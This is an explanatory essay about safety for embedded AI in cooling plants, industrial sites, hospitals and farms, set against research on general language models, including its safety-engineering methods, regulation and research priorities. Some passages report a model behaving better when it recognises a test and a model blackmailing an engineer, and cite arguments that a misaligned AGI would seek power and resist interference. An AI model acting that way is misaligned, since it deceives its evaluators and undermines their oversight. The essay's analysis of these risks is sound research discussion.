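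Every five minutes, the software takes in 50 measurements and generates up to about 100,000 combinations of settings. Ten neural networks predict how much energy each combination would use and whether it would push a temperature or flow past its limit. The software discards the combinations that break a rule and usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use. About 5% of the time, it tries a promising combination with a less certain forecast to learn from the result.

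Fifty-nine of the rules restricted the settings themselves, such as keeping a chiller's target temperature between 40 and 52 °F, and the software could guarantee that these were met. Another 24 restricted how the plant responded, which the software could only predict. To leave a margin for error, it added the spread of the networks' predictions to their average. Under a 45 °F limit, it would reject a setting if the networks predicted 44.5 °F on average with a spread of 0.8 °F.

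The old rule-based controller remained the default, and an operator had to flip a switch to let the AI take over. Control went back to the old rules automatically if the AI broke a limit by too much or found no acceptable setting, and either company could switch the AI off whenever its staff felt uneasy. After that, someone had to turn it back on by hand.

The AI used 9% less energy than the old controller at the campus and 13% less at the other site, and it kept within the limits about as often. The two controllers ran on alternate days for three months, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. They had tuned the old controller first, so the AI might save more in a typical building. But it saved less in hot weather, and the trials ran mostly in milder seasons, so the savings over a whole year could be smaller.

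Building managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down limits that ruled out every unacceptable one in advance. Some of their rules conflicted and left the AI with no permitted settings. Others forbade things that the old controller did routinely. This is the problem of specifying what people want, and the engineers solved it by talking with the managers for months.

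Ordinary accuracy tests missed another fault in the AI's networks. The old controller had rarely changed its settings, so networks trained on its records could predict energy use well without using the settings at all. Such a network is useless for choosing settings. The team wrote a few dozen tests based on what cooling engineers know, for example that running two chillers wastes energy when one is enough. They then decided whether to deploy a new model mainly by how it did on these tests, even when its average prediction error was worse.

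One success is a little worrying. The water in the main supply pipe had to stay at or below 45 °F. A chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one in the pipe, so the AI learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the pipe's reading to 45 °F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it is one if the pipe's thermometer is right. If it reads 2 °F low, the water is really at 47 °F, above the limit. The limit, the AI's forecasts and the automatic fallback would then all rely on the same wrong reading, as in the greenhouse, so a spare thermometer in the pipe would help more than a better algorithm.

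Learned cooling has not clearly spread since. In March 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* still based its case for reinforcement learning in commercial buildings on these two trials, and noted that they were not a broad, lasting rollout. It doesn't count Google's well-known data-centre cooling as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that a learned controller ran the cooling. However, Luo and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, describe their algorithm as similar to the one used in the data centres.

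### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that looking for broken parts misses the causes of many accidents. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that unfolding the legs jolted their sensors, and the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors behaved as engineers expected and the software met its specification, but the two didn't work together.

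Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Anyone or anything in control of a process acts on some model of its state, which might be an operator's understanding or a number in a computer. Accidents happen when that model is wrong, or when several controllers act in ways that don't fit together. Her method of analysis, STPA, looks at each action and considers four ways it could be dangerous. For a hospital alert, they would be:

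- No alert comes although the patient is getting worse.
- An alert sends the response team to a patient who doesn't need it while another patient does.
- The alert comes too late.
- The alert stops before anyone has responded.

The second item would be easy to miss in a test of the software alone, because the harm happens to a different patient.

Alarm overload fits this view well. Suppose a control room has 12 monitoring systems whose specifications each allow one false alarm an hour. If an operator needs four minutes to check an alarm, false alarms can take up 48 minutes of every hour, leaving 12 minutes to run the plant even though every system meets its specification. Improving one system would hardly help. Someone has to limit the total number of false alarms, but often nobody has that job because each system comes from a different supplier.

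CISA and its partner agencies list alarm errors among the risks of AI in industrial plants, because false or missed alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. They also warn that operators may rely too much on AI. Suppose an operator notices 80% of faults and an AI monitor notices 90%. If they work independently, only 2% of faults escape both. If the operator comes to trust the monitor and stops looking, 10% go unnoticed. That is still better than the 20% the operator would miss alone, so the plant's managers may be pleased with the monitor and never realise that the plant is missing five times as many faults as it would if the operator kept looking.

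Loss of skill develops more slowly than the other problems. The agencies want plants to be able to go back to ordinary automation or manual control when an AI fails, but operators may forget how to run the equipment by hand, and they get less practice as the AI becomes more reliable. If the AI hands over control once in 200 shifts, an operator might have to take over about once a year, probably during an emergency.

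A plant could schedule days for staff to practice working without the AI. If the AI cuts energy use by 10%, switching it off one day in 20 would lower the average saving to 9.5%. The agencies also suggest teaching staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or the sound and feel of a machine. They give no figures on how quickly skills fade.

### Advice for industrial plants

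The agencies' guidance, dated 3 December 2025, covers much more than human error. It numbers the layers of a plant's networks. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, where they might detect a failing pump or help balance a load. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, which are the business networks.

This mostly describes current practice, but the agencies also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants, because the models can make up plausible falsehoods.

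Language models have improved since then and may now make fewer such errors, but that alone wouldn't satisfy a safety engineer. Based on the SIL table, a model would need about 300 perfect results in realistic emergencies to support a claim of level 2, and 3,000 for level 3. A mechanical relief valve can stay in service for years with the same design, but a developer that replaces its model every few months would have to repeat the tests each time, unless it could show that the old results still applied.

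The agencies also name model drift as a risk. They recommend recording the AI's inputs and outputs, setting thresholds for safe behaviour, and switching back to a non-AI system if performance falls below them. Data should preferably flow out of the plant's control network without giving the AI permanent access to the network.

CISA and the other agencies, whose guidance is voluntary, acknowledge that engineers can currently certify little of this. They note that international AI standards mostly suit office computing, that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure, and that nobody knows whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial plants.

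### Standards still in progress

International standards bodies have begun to address AI in safety engineering. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers using AI inside a safety function, protecting AI-controlled equipment with a safety function that contains no AI, and using AI to help design safety functions.

Protecting the equipment with a separate, conventional system is by far the easiest arrangement to justify, and the Fadhili gas plant did roughly this. The strawberry robot would need the harder arrangement, in which the AI is itself the safety function, because its detector has to recognise people and that is difficult without machine learning.

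TR 5469 is a technical report, which describes methods but doesn't set requirements. In May 2024, ISO/IEC registered a successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements and guidance. A third part, with examples of how to apply them, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

### What the law requires

In Europe, the strictest duties under the EU's AI Act fall on "high-risk" systems, but most of those duties do not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments that delay them are now in force. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

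| Type of high-risk AI | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 |

CADE Project's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* notes that the listed fields can also include critical infrastructure. An AI safety component in a gas or water network could therefore count as high-risk.

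SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists machinery as a special case under the amended Act. Machinery also has its own EU regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, which requires an outside body to assess certain safety components that use machine learning. These could include a system that stops a tractor when someone walks in front of it, but probably not a sprayer's weed detector, since missing a weed doesn't injure anyone.

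In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A significant change to that software would normally need a new review, which is awkward for machine-learning software because its makers want to keep retraining it. Congress approved an alternative in 2022, and the FDA finalised guidance on it for AI in December 2024. A manufacturer can now submit a plan with its product that sets out the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

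This makes it easier to correct a model as patients and equipment change, but the plan has to require the manufacturer to track what happens to patients, preferably against a comparison group, as well as how well the model predicts. The radiotherapy model's AUC rose while more patients died, so a plan that accepted any update with a stable or rising AUC would have allowed it.

### What falls outside

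US law also leaves much hospital software outside the FDA's authority. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes administrative software from the definition of a medical device, including software for scheduling appointments, managing inventory and predicting patients' use of care from past insurance claims. Device rules therefore probably don't cover the overbooking software that made one group of patients wait longer. They might not cover the product that used cost as a measure of medical need either, even though it influenced who received extra care. Anti-discrimination law may still apply to both, but it is usually enforced after the harm has happened.

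The AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers emergency triage, but not ordinary appointment booking, general farm advice or stock control. It also covers software that monitors warehouse workers and evaluates their performance, because the list includes employment.

Taken together, safety engineering and the rules built on it cover some kinds of harm much better than others:

| System | Harm they mainly address | Harm they mostly leave out |
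|---|---|---|
| Gas-plant controllers | Fires, leaks and explosions | Wasted steam, gradual wear |
| Weed sprayer | Injuries from the machine | Missed weeds, a badly chosen dose |
| Hospital scheduling | Few | Longer waits for some patients |
| Stock model | Few | Empty shelves, spoiled food |
| Farm advice | Few | Lost yield, wasted fertiliser |

Adding more systems to regulators' lists wouldn't be enough to make the engineering methods work on them. A shut-off valve needs a measurable danger, enough time to react and a safe state to return to. An order for shampoo has no obvious safe state, since ordering nothing empties the shelf and ordering too much fills the warehouse. Alibaba's old replenishment method would be a reasonable fallback, but a monitor would have to detect when to switch to it, and it may take weeks to find out that the orders were wrong.

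Wrongly chosen objectives are harder still to catch. A program that maximises yield instead of profit can run for years without breaking any limit. If an engineer capped nitrogen at 250 kg a hectare to protect the stream, the program would go on recommending its wasteful 200 kg. Hazard analysis might reveal the problem if the people doing it counted lost profit as a harm. Leveson's definition of an accident allows that, but functional safety is usually too narrow to include it.

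### Safety cases at the AI laboratories

Ideas from safety engineering have also reached the companies that build general language models. One is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for the strawberry robot might claim that workers are very unlikely to suffer eye injuries, because the robot detects people and pauses before they get too close. The model checker's results would support that claim only if someone had measured the detector's accuracy in real tunnels. Writing out the argument makes it easy to see that this measurement is missing.

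In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI credited the idea to other safety-critical industries and was still working on a framework for the documentation. It called full safety cases an aspiration and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the protections the company uses from training to deployment, including sandboxes and monitoring.

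Good evidence may be harder to get for a language model than for a machine, because a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested, while a relief valve works the same whether or not an inspector is present. A safety case for Claude Sonnet 4.5 based only on the blackmail test would have looked convincing, even though the model behaved worse in unfamiliar scenarios.

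## Is the focus on general language models justified?

The small share of AI safety papers about farms and gas plants is a sign of neglect only if those systems warranted more research, and people who defend the focus on language models think they didn't. A small share could be reasonable if problems in those systems are rare or if another field deals with them.

### The gravest risks first

According to the argument from severity, research should go first to wherever the possible harm is greatest. General models could do far more harm than any sprayer or stock model, so research should concentrate on them.

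In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) defend the first premise. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that does virtually all intellectual work much better than people. They argue that an AGI with the wrong goal would have a reason to acquire power and resources, which help with almost any goal, and to stop people from interfering. One objection is that such a system might run on a collection of habits instead of pursuing a single goal. They reply that it would probably still be able to plan, and that a planner would notice how useful power is. They call the argument credible but not proven.

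Many experts share the worry. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks over the next five years. The survey defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new precautions | With practical precautions |
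|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Companies or states racing to deploy AI | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts held governments and developers of general models most responsible for dealing with the risks. Saeri and colleagues add that action by the organisations using AI would be too late or too small in scale to prevent the worst harms.

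These figures are opinions, and each expert rated only risks in their own field, which people may tend to overrate. The financial threshold is also much easier to reach than the one for deaths. The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with precautions. One of those risks is AI that performs unreliably when conditions change, which is the closest match to a drifting sensor. The experts rated farming and manufacturing as less vulnerable than most sectors, but those two use less AI so far, and that could change.

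The second premise is weaker because a serious risk justifies more research only if the research reduces that risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung themselves argue that many alignment techniques could increase the risk of misuse. For example, a model that does exactly what its user wants is more dangerous if the user wants to build a weapon.

### The best available subjects

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also argue that language models seem the most suitable for learning about misalignment because they are the most generally capable models available. Developers already build agents around them, and similar models may direct future robots. If so, research on current chatbots could help make robotic tractors safe.

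Researchers can study some failures, such as blackmail, only in a capable system, not in a sepsis score. But a narrow system is sometimes better to study, because researchers can write down its true goal and measure how far it departs from that goal. Pan and colleagues did this with simulated traffic and insulin, and the penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues developed works for both an insulin controller and a chatbot. Researchers also can't learn about sensor errors, such as a thermometer that reads 2 °C low, by studying a language model with perfect records.

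The point about robots depends on whether good behaviour in conversation carries over to action, and experiments on that have had mixed results. This point is a better reason to study language models that operate equipment than to study them in a chat window.

### Somebody else's job

The division-of-labour argument is that researchers who know language models should stick to them, because plant engineers, medical regulators and equipment makers already look after embedded systems and know them far better than alignment researchers do.

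Some of the best evidence for this comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who criticise the worry about superintelligence. They argue that the companies that make and use AI should have the main responsibility for preventing accidents, with regulation filling the gaps, and they point to self-driving cars as an example. Cruise deployed its cars aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety.

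They also give social media as a counterexample, where market pressure and regulators did much less. When a car hits someone, everyone can see which product was involved, but it is very hard to trace a teenager's unhappiness to a recommendation algorithm. Embedded AI can cause both kinds of harm. If a sprayer injures a worker, the cause is easy to see, but if scheduling software makes one group of patients wait longer, they may never find out why.

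Some safety engineers don't think their own profession is ready either. In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues observe that the debate about responsible AI rarely deals with safety-critical systems. Regulators increasingly expect safety engineers to show that they use AI responsibly, but the researchers say the discipline lacks the conceptual groundwork. Each profession could easily assume that the other is dealing with the problem.

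### Harm that has already happened

Critics of this focus argue that deployed systems are hurting people now, and that safety research should start with accidents that have already happened instead of imagined ones. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares the agenda of Amodei and colleagues with real failures.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to identify the woman, who was crossing away from a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber managers already had a way to review what operators were doing but rarely used it, and investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture", though in the terms of alignment research the crash looks like a problem of absent supervision. In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the car didn't distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have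 overridden the system but had come to rely on it too much.

Their medical example is IBM's Watson, on which a Houston cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law blocked access to patient records, so Watson was trained on treatment guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a remarkable new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors rewrote the lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's advice. The centre dropped the project before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on a patient, so the project wasted money but did not injure anyone.

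None of these cases comes from a farm, warehouse or plant. The crashes are also weak evidence of a need for more technical research. If managers ignored a monitoring tool they already had, a better one might not have saved the woman in Tempe, so her death is a stronger argument for inspectors and better-run companies. Raji and Dobbe largely agree, since they want safety research to study engineering practice and the people a system affects.

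The software that used cost as a measure of medical need is a better example for the critics, because it disadvantaged real patients and researchers found a technical fix. But defenders can reply that a record of past accidents can't include a kind of accident that hasn't happened yet.

### Who sets the agenda

Strauss and colleagues suspect that profit explains the agenda better than risk does. They argue that a few companies have an outsized influence on research. The five companies' generative AI papers received about 120,000 citations and the six universities' about 79,000, although the universities published far more. They also argue that these companies gain from making models more appealing and risk lawsuits if they publicise harm from products in use. They conclude that, as a result, research drifts towards testing models before release. They also blame what they call "x-risk" ideology,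 meaning a preoccupation with threats to humanity's survival.

Even if companies study language models because they sell them, the agenda could still be sound, since they would do so whether or not the argument from severity was correct. Universities don't sell language models, yet their share of papers on high-stakes subjects was only two percentage points higher than the companies' share, so commercial pressure on the companies can't be the whole explanation for the focus on these models.

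Makers of embedded AI have the same incentives. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Epic's first sepsis model used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis as an input. This made the model look better in testing than it could be in use, and researchers outside the company had to show how poorly it performed. The argument from incentives is therefore a stronger reason to let outsiders examine both chatbots and hospital AI than to move researchers from chatbots to hospitals. Strauss and colleagues propose giving academics limited samples of data from AI systems in use, letting auditors see more under confidentiality agreements, and allowing regulators to demand whatever they need.

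### Nobody in charge of it

Some people who work in computer security think there is a greater shortage of staff than of research. They argue that the developer of a model can't see how each hospital or warehouse uses it, so every organisation that relies on AI needs someone with the skill to spot trouble and the authority to switch the system off. Many have no such person, and sending most safety specialists to AI laboratories makes this worse.

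In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) offer indirect evidence. They searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgement of the same 24 risks. They estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledged none. Companies in the information sector acknowledged an average of 3.8 risks, compared with 0.5 in trade, transport and utilities, and 0.4 in a group that combines farming, mining, construction and much of manufacturing.

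A company can manage a risk without writing about it, though. Among the 100 largest, 71 described a precaution and 68 acknowledged a specific risk, so at least three described a precaution without acknowledging a specific risk. A chemical plant might also cover the risk of a faulty AI controller in its ordinary hazard analysis and never mention it in the annual report. If the shortage is real, much of the remedy is to hire people. A hospital needs someone who checks its alerts every week more than it needs another paper, although that person will need methods that work on alerts.

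### Does a broken thermometer count?

Part of the dispute is about a word. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use Christiano's narrow sense of alignment, which is about what a system is trying to do. Narayanan and Kapoor draw the line elsewhere. For them, a misaligned system works as designed or commanded, but the design or command failed to capture what people intended. They call other failures accidents. Here is what each definition counts as misalignment:

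| Failure | Narrow sense | Narayanan and Kapoor | Wide sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thermometer drifts and the lobby gets too warm | No | No | Yes |
| A program maximises yield when the farmer wanted profit | Doubtful, since it may not try to do anything | Yes | Yes |
| A language model blackmails an engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software enforces a pace that managers chose and that injures workers | No | No | Yes |

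In 2016 Amodei and colleagues avoided the problem by writing about accidents, which they defined as harmful and unexpected results from a system whose designer had a goal in mind. This definition covers the first three rows. Raji and Dobbe object that it assumes the designer meant well, and the last row shows why that matters. A 2023 article in The Conversation goes further and argues that alignment is poorly defined, and that treating it as a technical problem lets technologists decide which risks and values count.

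How alignment is defined may affect who gets funding and whether young researchers consider irrigation part of the field, but it doesn't change how many people get hurt. The narrow definition is useful because it picks out failures that require a particular kind of expertise, whereas the wide one includes tasks such as recalibrating a thermometer.

One way to decide is to test whether the same methods fix failures in both chatbots and embedded systems. If penalties for departing from normal practice prevent reward hacking in working plants as well as in chatbots, defenders of the narrow sense of alignment should accept that part of embedded safety belongs in their field. Critics should stop calling embedded failures neglected alignment problems if most of them turn out to need only better instruments and maintenance.

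### How soon will general models run operations?

Research on general language models is research on embedded AI if those models will soon be setting fertiliser doses and valve positions, but mostly not if narrow systems continue to do this for decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting child maltreatment, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. Factories took nearly 40 years to become much more productive with electricity, because owners first had to redesign them around it. Self-driving cars needed over two decades of development, because a car can't safely learn from millions of crashes the way a chess program can from millions of lost games.

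In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing quickly, so rapid technical progress doesn't refute this view. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that the effects may well be gradual at first, but that this doesn't make AI like earlier technologies. An agent that can redesign a factory's procedures might remove some of the delay that factory owners faced with electricity, though permits and harvests would still take time.

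Adoption is rising. Saeri and colleagues cite US Census Bureau figures showing that the share of companies with at least 250 employees that use AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August. Across US businesses of all sizes, it was 22%. But these figures don't separate general models from narrow ones, or AI used in a warehouse's ordering system from AI used for an office worker's emails, and they don't show how much each company uses AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

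There seems to be no 2026 count of how often general models have replaced narrow ones in farming, logistics, industrial control or hospital operations. The examples suggest that general and narrow models mostly do different jobs. Narrow systems control See & Spray's nozzles, Alibaba's orders, the equipment at Fadhili and the alerts at RWJBarnabas, while general models mostly give advice. For instance, OpenAI's engineers have worked with John Deere and directly with farmers on personalised pesticide recommendations, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide. The main exceptions are the few small shops and the café where language models have ordered stock.

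The next step may be to combine a general model that chooses the target temperature with a narrow controller that moves the valve. Research on general models would then matter more, but a bad thermometer could cause errors in both the model and the controller.

Measuring the share of doses, orders and valve movements that general models choose without a person approving each one would settle this question. Critics would have to accept that work on general models was good preparation if that share rose quickly. If it stayed near zero for ten years while narrow systems spread, defenders would have to give up the claim that their research will soon cover embedded AI. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their tests of AI agents into an early warning system for capabilities that could transform particular fields, but they note that a capability doesn't always lead to use.

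### What one more researcher adds

Even if general models matter more, the next researcher might do more good elsewhere, because researchers in a crowded field may already have solved the easiest problems. This could be true if, for example, safety research on general models were 20 times as important as research on embedded systems but had 50 times as many researchers.

If every doubling of the number of researchers brings the same benefit, the value of one more is proportional to importance divided by the number already there. A new researcher in the crowded field then adds

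20 ÷ 50 = 0.4

times as much as one in the emptier field. But if the benefit grows with the square root of the number of researchers, the result is

20 ÷ √50 = 2.8.

The same field is now nearly three times the better choice. Nobody has measured which curve is closer to the truth.

The figure of 50 is just as uncertain, because it depends on who counts as working on embedded systems. If reliability researchers and safety engineers do, the crowded field might have only five times as many people. The next researcher would then contribute more in the crowded field under either assumption, by a factor of 4 or 8.9.

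A research area can also be neglected because the work is hard. Testing a fertiliser controller may require hundreds of fields, four seasons and a manufacturer willing to share its data, while testing a chatbot can start right away. But a single good study can matter a great deal in a neglected area, as the University of Michigan's test of Epic's sepsis score did.

Researchers also can't easily switch between these fields. An expert in soil sensors may have little to offer an AI laboratory, and a specialist in the inner workings of language models may need at least a year to become much help to a farm.

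A funder could test whether the focus on language models is justified by giving similar grants to ten projects on embedded systems and ten on language models, then checking after five years which ones had led an operator or developer to change a system in use. If the embedded projects mostly rediscovered what control engineers already knew, that would favour keeping the present focus. If they found faults that farms and hospitals then fixed, that would favour moving some of the money to embedded systems.
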